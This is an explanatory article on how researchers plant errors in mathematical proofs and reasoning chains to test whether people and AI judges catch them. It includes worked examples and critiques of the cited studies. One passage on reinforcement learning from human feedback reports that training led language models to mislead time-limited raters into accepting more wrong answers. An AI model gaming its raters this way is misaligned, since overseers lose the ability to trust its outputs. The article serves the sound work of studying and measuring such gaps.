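# Inserting Step-Level Errors into Mathematical Proofs and Reasoning Chains

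## Steps, errors and the reason for planting them

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually work through a mathematical problem in writing before they give an answer. A teacher, a paid rater of AI output or a second language model then has to check the work, and any of them can miss a wrong step. To measure how often this happens, researchers take a solution they know to be correct, make one step wrong, record which step they changed, and give the altered solution to the checker. They also use altered solutions to test whether a wrong step changes the final answer, and whether a model given the wrong step continues reasoning from it. The problems range from school arithmetic to university mathematics and physics, and some researchers also insert errors into computer code.

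### Chains, steps and first errors

A *reasoning chain* is a solution written as a sequence of steps that ends in an answer or a proved statement. A *step* is one unit of the chain, usually a line, sentence or short paragraph, that a reader can judge right or wrong given what precedes it. A step's *prefix* is the problem plus every earlier step. In notation close to that of *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a chain is a problem q followed by steps s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, and the prefix of sₖ is (q, s₁, …, sₖ₋₁). A step is wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from its prefix. The *first error* is the earliest wrong step.

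The boundary between steps is partly a matter of convention. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 model-written solutions and had experts mark the first error in each. Some models put a blank line after every fragment while others packed several deductions into one paragraph, so the researchers had another model redo the paragraph breaks to make each step a complete piece of reasoning. How a solution is divided affects the scores, since it is easier to find the error among four paragraphs than among twenty lines.

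Researchers also differ over what makes a step wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest step that commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's earlier reasoning. They don't count an abandoned approach or a plausible but unproven claim as an error. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) are stricter in *Hard2Verify* and give no credit to a step that rests on an unjustified claim. For written proofs, *FaithSieve* (2026) defines the first erroneous step as the earliest one that makes the proof mathematically unreliable. It credits an older dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, with first making the search for that step a separate test.

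Zheng and colleagues label only the earliest error in a solution, because they regard the correctness of later steps that build on it as debatable. In their example, one step gives x = 2 where the right value is 3, and the next steps apply valid algebra to x = 2. Each of those later steps is a *carried-forward error*, a step that reasons correctly from an earlier wrong result. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) instructs its *judge*, a language model that assesses another's reasoning, not to count such a step as an error. Pandit and colleagues mark it incorrect, because in a mathematics competition the whole solution has to be right for full points. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) also marks steps that build on a mistake as incorrect, but marks a later step as correct if it repairs the mistake or starts a sound new approach. In *Premise-Augmented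 Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) call a carried-forward error an "accumulation error", to distinguish it from a "native" error, which is wrong in itself.

A ten-step chain with a slip at step 2, and eight valid steps built on it, has one wrong step under a rule that counts only the slip and nine under a rule that also counts the steps built on it. The first error is at step 2 under every rule. Jia and colleagues avoid this dispute by labelling the chain up to each step as 0 if it contains no error and 1 if it does. The label can change only once, at the first error. They use these labels to train a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution rather than only its answer.

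### Why researchers plant errors

A *natural error* is one that a model or person made without being asked to. An expert has to find the error before anyone can use it to score a reader, and this is slow. Pandit and colleagues spent over 500 hours of human labour on 200 solutions containing 1,860 steps, or more than two and a half hours per solution. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics and gave them reference solutions. They assigned three annotators to each solution, added up to two more when the three disagreed, and discarded the roughly 30% of solutions for which no three annotators reached the same result.

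Even then, people can disagree about where the error is. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists mark the first error in 174 model-written physics solutions, and separately had two AI models debate where it was. The physicists and the models agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79.3% of the time. Where both named a step, they named the same one only 51.4% of the time, so the lead author had to settle the disputed cases. Human annotators also disagreed with each other. In a pilot with six of them, pairwise agreement on the exact step was 43.4%. If the answer key is that uncertain, a reader marked wrong for missing the error may be right.

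A *planted error* is one that a researcher deliberately puts into a correct chain at a recorded step. Planting errors takes less work than searching for them, but the results still need checking. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) call accurate error labels "expensive and time-consuming to produce". They split expert-written solutions into numbered sentences, then had GPT-4 corrupt the solutions and report which sentence it had changed. They still checked every result by hand, and kept 95 of 187 questions.

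Planting also gives the researcher control. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, wanted to know which of six ways of laying out a solution best helps people check it. They needed errors at known places in all six layouts, and natural errors do not turn up to order. They planted 42, and rotated them so that different participants saw the same solution with the error and without it. That allowed them to measure three things:

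- *Detection* is saying that a chain contains an error somewhere.
- *Localization* is naming the step where the first error lies.
- A *false alarm* is reporting an error in a chain that has none.

The clean copy matters because it can match the flawed version in length, style and problem, and differ from it at only one step. Natural wrong solutions differ from right ones in other ways too. In the collection of Zheng and colleagues, they usually have more steps, so a reader who distrusts long solutions would do fairly well without checking any algebra. Planted errors are less realistic, since they may not resemble the ones models make, which is why Yeadon and colleagues and Pandit and colleagues both chose natural errors despite the cost.

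How much readers miss matters for training language models. Developers train many of these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. A flaw that raters miss doesn't lower the model's reward, and if it makes an answer look better, training reinforces it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on question answering and programming, with raters who had three minutes per answer and ten per program. Training raised the raters' approval but barely raised correctness. With one of the question-answering rewards, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% before training to 65.1% after it; in programming, the share rose by 18.3 percentage points. The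 models were small, and the programming reward came from two simple automatic tests chosen to imitate how people check code, not from ratings. Still, the result is what we would expect if training favours flaws that raters miss.

Researchers can measure those gaps by planting errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) used contractors representative of those who worked on ChatGPT to test how often a second person caught bugs inserted into code.

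### One equation, three planted errors

Take the equation x² = 3x and ask for the sum of its solutions. A correct chain runs:

1. Move everything to one side: x² − 3x = 0.
2. Factor: x(x − 3) = 0.
3. A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so x = 0 or x = 3.
4. The sum is 0 + 3 = 3.

Here are three ways to spoil it.

(a) *Wrong algebra.* Step 2 becomes x(x + 3) = 0. The left side expands to x² + 3x, which does not match step 1. The solutions are then 0 and −3.

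(b) *Invalid inference.* The chain reads "3 satisfies the equation, therefore x = 3" in place of the factoring. The first half is true, since 9 = 9, but the conclusion does not follow, because showing that a number is a solution does not show that it is the only one.

(c) *Missing case.* The chain divides both sides of x² = 3x by x and gets x = 3. This step is valid only if x ≠ 0, and the chain omits the case x = 0, which is also a solution.

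A problem-setter could keep the three errors and ask for the number of solutions, or the sum of their squares, instead of their sum.

| Chain | Solutions reached | Sum of solutions | Number of solutions | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 and 3 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| (a) Wrong algebra | 0 and −3 | −3 (wrong) | 2 | 9 |
| (b) Invalid inference | 3 | 3 | 1 (wrong) | 9 |
| (c) Missing case | 3 | 3 | 1 (wrong) | 9 |

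A *propagated error* is a wrong step that makes the final answer wrong, and a *contained error* is a wrong step that leaves it right. The sign slip propagates when the final answer is the sum of the solutions, but it is contained when the final answer is their count, because there are still two solutions. Losing the solution 0 changes the count but not the sum. All three errors are contained when the final answer is the sum of squares, because squaring removes the sign and 0² is 0, so a grader who checked only that answer would pass every chain in the table.

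Whether an error propagates depends on what the problem asks, so nobody can tell from the step alone. Recchia and colleagues encountered this by accident when the corrupted solutions to four of their 95 questions reached the correct answer despite serious calculation errors.

### Three meanings of propagation

In the table, every step after the false one follows from it. Many experiments do not work that way, and researchers who write about errors "propagating" may mean any of three procedures. The sign slip at step 2 shows how the three differ.

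**The later steps stay unchanged.** Step 2 now reads x(x + 3) = 0, but step 3 still reads "x = 0 or x = 3" and step 4 still gives 3. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, produce chains like this with a program that changes one number in the middle of a solution to a close but wrong value. The final answer is right only because the program left it alone, so it doesn't show how the error affects the problem. The edit also leaves a clue, since step 3 no longer follows from step 2. Markers could disagree about whether that makes step 3 a second error, because it still follows from step 1, but the first error is in step 2 either way.

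**Someone recomputes the later steps from the false one.** Step 3 becomes "x = 0 or x = −3" and step 4 gives −3. This *recomputed chain* has one planted error and two carried-forward ones, and a reader can no longer find the planted error by looking for a later step that contradicts it. A language model usually does the rewriting. *LEMMA* (2025) instructs it to play a careless student, make an error of a given type, and continue to a wrong answer without correcting the error. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) instructs it to continue a student's solution "preserving all mistakes".

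The two procedures are easy to mix up, even within one prompt. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) instructs a model to plant one error that changes the final answer and to keep all other steps identical. In the accompanying example, a shopping problem, two oranges at $3 each come to $5 instead of $6, and the total changes from $14 to $13 to match. A model that followed the instructions literally would leave the total at $14.

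**A model continues from the false step.** The researcher cuts the chain off after x(x + 3) = 0 and has a model write the rest. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used this method to test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. In one example, the correct chain calculates 24% of 30% as 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, found that this wasn't among the options, and chose a wrong one.

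Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, make the model continue the altered chain because a model that is shown the whole chain and asked for the answer in a new message can go back to the question and solve it again. They sort the continuations into three outcomes. Given x(x + 3) = 0, a model might write "x = 0 or x = −3" and follow the error to a sum of −3. It might notice the wrong sign and correct it openly. Or it might write "x = 0 or x = 3" without comment, as though step 2 had been right. Recomputing the chain algebraically from the sign error always gives −3, but the outcome of a continuation can differ between two models given the same prefix.

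## Wrong algebra and invalid inference

A reader can usually find false algebra by redoing the calculation. An invalid inference may end in a true statement, so the reader also has to check whether it follows from the steps before it.

In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) make roughly this distinction when they plant errors in solutions to competition problems. Their calculation errors include sign flips and dropped terms, and their reasoning errors include misapplied rules and unjustified inferences. For proofs that a program can check, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) defines a logic error more precisely, as a step that applies a rule of inference to formulas that do not hold at that point or that derives something other than what its line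 states.

### Wrong algebra

A sign flip often happens when someone expands a bracket:

1. 5 − 2(x − 3) = 1
2. 5 − 2x − 6 = 1

Line 2 should have + 6, because −2 times −3 is 6. The reader can check this by expanding the bracket again or by putting a number in for x. With x = 0, the left side is 11 in line 1 and −1 in line 2.

The same test works for a dropped term:

1. (x + 3)² = 16
2. x² + 9 = 16

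Line 2 is missing the term 6x. With x = 1, the left side is 16 in line 1 and 10 in line 2. With x = 0, it is 9 in both, so a badly chosen test value won't reveal the error.

Changed numbers need more care, because the reader's task depends on which number changed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, wrote separate editing rules for nine types of error and had GPT-4 apply them to word problems, which gave 1,800 spoiled solutions. In one of their problems a man makes three trips to a store, which take 168 minutes in total, and the last step works out the average as 168 / 3 = 56. Their rules allow several ways to spoil that step:

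- 168 / 3 = 55. Only the result changes.
- 168 / 2 = 84. The solution counts three trips as two, and the division is right.
- 168 × 3 = 504. The operator changes, and the rule requires a correct result for the new operator.
- 186 / 3 = 62. The step miscopies the total from the line before, and the division is right.

Recomputing the step exposes only the 55, because the other three equations are true. The reader has to go back to the problem and count the trips to catch the 84, and has to compare the 62 with the earlier line to see that it is wrong. The 504 is easier to catch, because an average cannot be larger than the total.

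GPT-4 did worst on errors that require redoing a calculation to detect. Averaged over Li and colleagues' four tasks, it recognized that a solution was wrong 68.1% of the time when the error was in the calculation and 98.8% of the time when it was in the operator. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may detect both kinds of error equally well.

Another way to insert an error is to swap two terms in a calculation. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (2024) lists ten wordings of an instruction to do this without admitting the mistake. The swap changes the result only if order matters, as it does in 12 − 5 but not in 12 + 5.

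Some false formulas don't contradict any earlier line. In an example from Amjith and colleagues, the solution opens by stating that each interior angle of a regular n-sided polygon measures 180n/(n − 2) degrees. The correct formula is 180(n − 2)/n. A reader who doesn't remember it can test the false formula on a square, where it gives 360 degrees instead of 90.

### Invalid inference

One way to break an inference is to use the converse of a true implication:

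1. If the sum a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … converges, its terms tend to 0.
2. The terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … tend to 0.
3. Therefore this sum converges.

Lines 1 and 2 are true, but the sum grows without limit. Line 1 lets us infer something about the terms if the sum converges, but the argument uses it in reverse, to infer convergence from the terms. To catch this, the reader has to write out the implication and check whether the chain has established its premise or its conclusion.

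Confusing a statement with its converse is an error with a location only if it happens within a step. Suppose the task is to prove that n is even whenever n² is even, but the chain proves that n² is even whenever n is. Every line may be valid. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* notes this case, in which a completed proof reaches the wrong conclusion without any one line being at fault.

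Reversed inequalities are closer to algebra:

1. −2x < 6
2. x < −3

Dividing by a negative number reverses an inequality, so line 2 should be x > −3. The reader can catch the error by recalling this rule or by testing a value such as zero, which satisfies line 1 but not line 2. A reversal can also break a chain of comparisons. From a < b and b < c we get a < c, but from a < b and c < b we can't tell which of a and c is larger. To catch this error, the reader has to compare the two inequalities and check that b is the larger term in one and the smaller in the other.

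Swapping quantifiers means changing the order of "for every" and "there is":

1. For every whole number n there is a larger whole number m.
2. Therefore there is a whole number m larger than every whole number n.

In line 1, m can depend on n (for example, m = n + 1). In line 2, a single m has to work for all n, and no such number exists. The two lines contain almost the same words, so a reader is unlikely to notice the problem by skimming and has to check what m depends on.

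A theorem used without its conditions looks like this:

1. The function 1/x is continuous for 0 < x < 1.
2. By the extreme value theorem, it has a maximum there.

The theorem requires an interval that includes its endpoints. This one doesn't, and 1/x grows without limit as x approaches 0. Recomputing won't reveal the error, and no earlier line contradicts line 2, so the reader can catch it only by remembering what the theorem requires. If the condition holds but the chain doesn't mention it, the error is a missing justification.

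Circular steps can be harder still. Take the task of proving that n is even whenever n² is even:

1. Suppose n² is even.
2. Then n = 2k for some whole number k.
3. So n is even.

Every line is true given the one before it, and no counterexample exists, because the theorem is true. But line 2 merely restates that n is even, which the chain is supposed to prove. To find the error, the reader has to compare each line with the statement to be proved and ask what supports that line.

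People who know the subject well may be especially likely to miss a circular step, since they can supply the missing argument without noticing. One of the grading prompts in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells the model not to fill in gaps. It also tells the model to work through the proof by quoting a few sentences at a time and checking each passage for invalid inferences, unjustified claims and unjustified uses of theorems.

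Researchers often group these errors into broad classes. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) uses one class, "reasoning error", for invalid steps, unsupported inferences, circular arguments and missing cases, and groups inappropriate theorems with wrong formulas and definitions in another. A reader could miss every instance of one type of error without the score for its class showing it.

### Rules, models and experts

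Who or what makes the edit affects what the researcher controls and which clues a reader could use to find the error without following the mathematics.

| Method | What the researcher controls | Traces it tends to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule applied to the text | Place, kind and size of the change, the same way in every problem | Implausible values, equations whose sides disagree, a repeated pattern |
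| Language model told to make one change | Place and kind, as far as the model obeys | Fluent text, but little variety and sometimes changes nobody asked for |
| Expert writing by hand | Place, kind and subtlety | The writer's habits, and few examples |

*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) used a program with fixed rules to replace the result of a randomly chosen equation in solutions to school problems. It changed 9 × 4 = 36 to 9 × 4 = 15, and 40 − 7 = 33 to 40 − 7 = 89. A reader can reject 89 without doing the subtraction, because taking 7 from 40 cannot give more than 40. When Gemini 3 Flash was given that solution to continue, its output described 89 as a typo and used 33 instead. The program used by Taşaltı and colleagues chooses a value closer to the correct one, which avoids absurdly sized results, but the two sides of the equation are still unequal. To change the units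 in a solution, Aravindan and Kejriwal used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of a program so that the text would stay fluent.

Rules can change more than numbers when the proof is in a formal language. Lean is a programming language for proofs, and its compiler checks every step. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) made 260,125 broken proofs from 39,492 correct Lean proofs. For most of these, a program replaced one theorem with a related theorem whose conditions or conclusion differ slightly, which produces a misused theorem. For others, the program replaced one to three tactics, the commands that tell Lean how to carry out a step, with tactics that have a similar role.

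Some swaps leave the proof valid, so only the proofs that the compiler rejected were kept. The compiler may not report an error until many lines after the swap, so the error message can point to the wrong place.

**Language models.** Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, also worked in Lean, but had Claude Opus 4.5 make the changes. They wanted plausible-looking edits of one to three characters, and thought that rules were not enough to distinguish changes of meaning from syntax errors. Their prompt allowed exactly one change, such as a different theorem name, variable or operator. In a second version, Claude had to replace an assumption with a similar but wrong one. They then discarded any result that Lean could not read, any that it accepted as a valid proof, and any with only a superficial error.

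None of these filters counts the changes, so they do not show that the model made only one. A program that compared the two texts could check this. Lean can also reject a proof whose mathematics is correct. In one example, the correct proof gives Lean's transitivity rule the facts a < b and b < c, in that order, to conclude that a < c. The spoiled proof gives the same facts in the opposite order. Lean rejects it, but a mathematician would accept "b < c and a < b, so a < c". Tiny edits like these were hard to spot. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model tested, picked the correct proof in both orders of presentation for only 46% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%.

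When Wang and colleagues asked a model to insert an "interesting" error, it kept making the same few superficial changes. When they named a particular Lean pitfall, the model often left the pitfall out, altered the theorem itself or rewrote five to ten lines, and many of the results still compiled.

Yang and Li (2026), in *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, asked GPT-5 to write whole wrong solutions instead of editing single steps. They gave it 20 questions, the correct answers and definitions of five classes of student error, and requested one solution per class for each question. When they checked the 100 solutions themselves, they found that GPT-5 had missed the requested class in 18% of them, and in half of those that called for "structural blindness", a failure to see how the parts of a problem interact. When GPT-5 did the checking, the overall miss rate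 appeared to be only 8%. A researcher who lets a model label its own errors may therefore get many wrong labels.

Li and colleagues had more success with GPT-4, an older model. Three evaluators checked 180 of its solutions with inserted errors and found that 92.5% met the requirements. Li and colleagues used easier problems and gave much narrower instructions, such as to change the result of one calculation and nothing else. They also wrote examples of each error type by hand for GPT-4 to imitate.

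Wang and colleagues collected model errors at chosen steps of a proof without asking the model to make mistakes. They blanked out one line of a correct proof, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the correct line, and kept the 18,319 attempts that failed. This method controls where the error occurs but not what kind of error the model makes.

They then trained other models to repair the whole collection of broken proofs, and the results suggest that errors made by rule have a pattern a model can learn. After training, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model built to write Lean proofs, repaired 36.8% of the swapped theorems, up from 12.7%, and 41.7% of the swapped tactics, up from 19.6%. Its repair rate on the single lines that DeepSeek-V3 had got wrong fell from 20.0% to 18.5%. Part of the difference may come from practice, since swaps made up over 80% of the examples. But a swap from a fixed list is also easier to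 undo once a model has learned the list. An AI judge trained on errors planted by a program might likewise become good at finding that program's edits but few other errors.

A mathematician can plant errors that a rule cannot express, such as a quantifier swap that depends on what the symbols mean, and can explain exactly why the step is wrong. Writing errors by hand is slow, though, and the errors can follow a pattern. An expert who knows which step matters most to the argument may keep choosing it or keep repeating a favourite mistake, and a reader who saw enough examples could learn where to look. Writing a few examples by hand and having a model produce the rest, as Li and colleagues did, saves time but passes the expert's habits on to the model.

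### The NaturalProofs experiment

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, used one-line edits to test how a proof's length affects a model's ability to find an error in it. They had already found that models' accuracy on artificial puzzles, such as finding a route through a network, dropped abruptly once the puzzles were large enough. They wanted to know whether the same would happen with real mathematics.

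The researchers took their proofs from NaturalProofs, a collection of existing mathematical proofs. Half of the proofs have about 16 lines or fewer, and three quarters have about 32 or fewer, so a simple random sample would contain few long ones. To balance the set by line count, they sampled short, medium and long proofs separately. They then altered one randomly chosen line in each proof.

The prompt for the edit supplied a single line and asked for a version that was "incorrect but still mathematically sensible". It allowed one change to one mathematical property or relation, and told the model to leave the numbering, labels and spacing alone. The edits included:

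- "closed interval" to "open interval"
- = to ≠
- n = m to n > m
- "irrational" to "rational"
- \+ to −
- x² to x³

The model under test received the whole proof with the altered line in it. It had to judge whether the proof was correct and, if not, name the wrong line.

Accuracy fell sharply as the proofs got longer, much as it had on the puzzles. Rameshkumar and colleagues then ran a control on the unmodified proofs, where the right answer was always "no error". Accuracy again fell abruptly with length. They attribute the failures on these proofs to the dataset, which they call "quite noisy", or to models reporting errors that were not there. They conclude that their edits were not the only cause of the drop.

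The control makes the main result hard to interpret. Suppose a reader checks a proof from the top, wrongly objects to 2% of correct lines, and stops at the first objection. The reader will accept a correct proof of n lines with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% for 10 lines, 36% for 50 and 13% for 100. If a random line contains an error, and the reader always recognizes it on reaching it, the reader will still name the right line only 91%, 64% and 43% of the time at those lengths, because of false alarms on earlier lines. Accuracy falls with length even though the reader judges each line equally well in long and short proofs. But this decline is gradual, and Rameshkumar and colleagues describe an abrupt drop, so a constant rate of false alarms probably doesn't explain all of it.

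Some of the edits may not have produced an error. The model that made each edit saw only one line, so it could not check its change against the rest of the proof. Changing = to ≠ in a derived equation makes the line false, but changing "closed" to "open" in an assumption causes an error only if the proof later needs the endpoints. Rameshkumar and colleagues do not describe checking that each altered line was wrong. If a line was still correct, the scoring would have counted a correct answer of "no error" as a failure.

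The models tested, which included o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, are long superseded, so the lengths at which they failed are weak evidence about current models. The design would have the same problem with newer models. One solution is to give each model both the original and altered versions of every proof, and to measure localization only on proofs whose original version the model accepts. If accuracy still fell with length on those proofs, false alarms on the original text would be a much less likely cause.

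## Missing cases and missing justification

A reader who checks every line of a proof can find false algebra and invalid inferences. But when a proof omits something, every written line may be true, so the reader has to notice what is missing.

### Two proofs that cover half the numbers

Take the claim that n² + n is even for every whole number n, with this proof:

1. Write n = 2k for some whole number k.
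2. Then n² + n = 4k² + 2k = 2(2k² + k), which is even.
3. So n² + n is even for every whole number n.

The algebra is right and the claim is true, but the proof assumes in line 1 that n is even and drops that restriction in line 3. Odd numbers need their own calculation. If n = 2k + 1, then n² + n = (2k + 1)(2k + 2), which is even because 2k + 2 is. Testing line 3 with numbers will never produce a counterexample, so to catch the omission, a reader has to compare the numbers the proof covers with the numbers in the claim.

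The same omission can hide a false claim. Suppose the task is to prove that n² always leaves remainder 1 on division by 4:

1. Write n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k.
2. Then n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 4(k² + k) + 1, which leaves remainder 1.
3. So n² leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 for every whole number n.

This fails for every even number, such as n = 2, since (2k)² = 4k² leaves remainder 0. The proof has the same form as the one for n² + n, and lines 1 and 2 are just as sound. A reader has to work out the missing case to tell how serious the omission is, because doing so completes the proof for n² + n but shows that this claim is false.

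In both proofs the first error is line 3, which doesn't follow from lines 1 and 2. But many writers would leave line 3 out, because the reader already knows what the proof is for. Then every remaining line is valid, and researchers who need a location for the error must choose one by convention. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman et al., 2026) uses the proof language Lean to label the steps of 10,634 model-written proofs, and marks the last step incorrect when a proof stops short. One of these proofs establishes an inequality, names a sum S in step 19, and ends there without reaching its conclusion. *LeanPRM* labels step 19 incorrect, although naming a sum is valid. Four commercial models accepted all 19 steps. They may have overlooked that the proof was unfinished, or they may have noticed but found no incorrect step.

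### Planting an omission and checking it

The standard proof that √2 is not a fraction offers several places to plant an omission:

1. Suppose √2 = a/b, where a and b are whole numbers with no common factor above 1.
2. Then a² = 2b², so a² is even.
3. So a is even, and a = 2k for some whole number k.
4. Then 4k² = 2b², so b² = 2k², and b is even too.
5. So a and b share the factor 2, which is a contradiction.

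One option is to delete a bridging step, so that the proof jumps from a² = 2b² to a = 2k. But deleting all of line 3 would leave a clue, because line 4 would then use k without any earlier line introducing it. C2-Faith, a test of AI judges, also uses deleted steps, and one of the edits in the study by Taşaltı and colleagues truncates the solution.

Another option is to drop a condition, such as "with no common factor above 1" in line 1. Line 1 is still valid without it. The first error is in line 5, which claims a contradiction even though a fraction's numerator and denominator can both be even, as in 4/6. A researcher who records the edited line as the answer will therefore mark the correct answer, line 5, as wrong.

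A researcher can also replace an argument with "clearly". The omitted argument can be one line of algebra, as with "clearly, b is even too" in line 4, or the entire proof, as with "clearly, no such a and b exist" after line 1. One grading prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* lists phrases that may signal a gap, including "it is clear that", "one can verify" and "by induction" where the solution doesn't carry out the induction. A judge with such a list could score well by searching for the phrases, unless the researcher also puts "clearly" in front of some sound steps.

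Deleting a case, as in the parity examples, doesn't always leave a gap. To prove that the larger and the smaller of two numbers x and y add up to x + y, it is enough to treat x ≥ y, because swapping the names gives the other case. To confirm that a deleted case matters, the researcher should find a value that the remaining cases don't cover, either directly or through a symmetry of this kind.

A counterexample can also confirm that a dropped condition matters. Suppose the step is "ac = bc, so a = b", and the researcher has removed the condition c ≠ 0. The values a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0 satisfy ac = bc but not a = b, so the step is invalid without the condition. If the problem states that c ≠ 0, these values are not allowed, and the step is still valid even though the proof doesn't restate the condition.

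Missing bridging steps are harder to check, because the conclusion is usually true and so has no counterexample. The researcher can instead test whether the conclusion follows from what is left. *ProofGap* (2026) turns each step of a written solution into a separate task, in which a model is given the facts available at that point and must derive the step's statement in a form that a proof checker accepts. It tests how well models prove things, not how well they find errors, but a researcher could adapt it by removing the deleted fact from the list and seeing whether a model can still reach the conclusion.

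Success would not always mean that the proof was complete. A good prover could easily show that n² + n is even for odd n, so it could derive line 3 of the first parity proof and report no gap. In principle, a theorem follows from any list of facts, even an empty one, if the prover may add whatever else it needs. The researcher therefore has to limit how much the prover may add, which means deciding how much a reader should have to supply.

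Failure is hard to interpret too. For one task in ProofGrid, the benchmark introduced in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou cut randomly chosen pieces out of 200 correct formal proofs, removing about two thirds of the average proof, and asked models to fill the gaps. In their worked example, one of the three missing pieces had contributed nothing to the proof, so any valid replacement would do. Someone who planted omissions by deleting steps at random would sometimes record an error where there was none.

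Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of these proofs when the checker overlooked minor slips in notation. On 50 longer proofs, with a median of 399 lines and 45 gaps, GPT-5.4 did best and completed 51%, while Claude Opus 4.5 completed none. Every gap could be filled, because the original proofs were correct, and half of the fillings in GPT-5.4's correct answers were a single line. A model's failure to fill a gap is therefore weak evidence that nobody could. Models also tended to do worse at filling gaps than at writing whole proofs, by 19 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest this is because the model has to work out and follow someone else's plan. Their task marks where each gap is, so it doesn't test whether a model would notice one.

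### When a gap counts as an error

No written proof justifies everything, so anyone who labels steps needs a rule for what a writer may leave out. Pandit and colleagues penalize unproven claims, while Yeadon and colleagues accept plausible ones. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) takes a middle position, instructing a model to flag a gap only if the proof depends on the step and a competent reader could not supply the missing justification by standard methods.

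Simplified versions of these rules give different labels to the two parity proofs and to a third proof. The third proof relies on the claim "clearly, x³ + y³ = z³ has no solution in positive whole numbers", which is true but takes ingenuity to prove.

| Omission | Every step needs support | Only false claims are errors | Needed gaps that standard methods can't fill are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² + n is even, shown for even n only | Error | No error | No error |
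| n² leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, shown for odd n only | Error | Error | Error |
| "Clearly, x³ + y³ = z³ has no solution…" | Error | No error | Error |

A dataset of these three proofs would contain one, two or three errors, depending on the rule for when an omission counts as an error. If a researcher plants all three omissions, records each as an error and doesn't tell the reader which rule to use, a reader who applies a more lenient rule will appear to have missed some.

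Zheng and colleagues count a missing condition or justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, and otherwise encourage annotators to use their own expertise. This leaves room for disagreement about the first parity proof, because the missing case affects whether the proof establishes the claim but not whether the claim is true.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues mark the first step that lacks justification, even if the step is true. A model writes each proof in ordinary language and pairs every step with a line of Lean. If Lean rejects a line, they label that step and all later ones incorrect, unless a second model attributes the failure to the Lean code alone.

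One of their labels shows how much the rule can matter. The theorem says that among 1,985 different numbers with no prime factor above 25, there are four whose product is a fourth power. Each of the nine primes below 26 appears in a number either an even or an odd number of times, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. Two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a square. Step 5 claims that any n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate matching pairs, and it outlines an induction in one long sentence. The dataset labels this step an "unjustified assumption", but the claim is true, because two numbers must match whenever more than 512 remain, so we can keep removing pairs until at most 512 are left. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted the whole proof, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at step 6.

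This label is not an isolated case. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 30 steps labeled "unjustified assumption", the most common class of error in their data, without showing it the labels. It judged 13 of them to be both true and adequately justified. The researchers attribute such cases mostly to sound steps whose Lean code failed for formal reasons, so some of the labels may be wrong rather than just strict.

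The choice of labelling rule may also affect models trained on the labels. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on their own data and another on PRM800K, an older collection of human step labels. The copy trained on their data did better on four of five tests but scored 8.1 points lower on ProcessBench, the test by Zheng and colleagues. They think most of this difference comes from the labelling rule. In a separate, longer training run, they counted how often the model flagged an earlier step than the one human annotators had marked. The count rose from 158 to 236 to 379 over three points in training.

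This could mean that the model had learned to object to true but unsupported steps, or just that it raised more false alarms. The researchers did not examine the early objections to find out which. The model trained on PRM800K had another advantage because the solutions in ProcessBench resemble its training data.

Some researchers record gaps separately so they don't have to choose a single rule. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) asks annotators for the first "fatal" error, which prevents the proof from establishing its conclusion, and for any earlier "recoverable" errors, which a minor correction or some added justification would repair. Users of the dataset can then count the recoverable errors or ignore them. The annotators still have to decide which gaps are recoverable, and the first parity proof could receive either label because it doesn't establish its conclusion but one more line would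 fix it.

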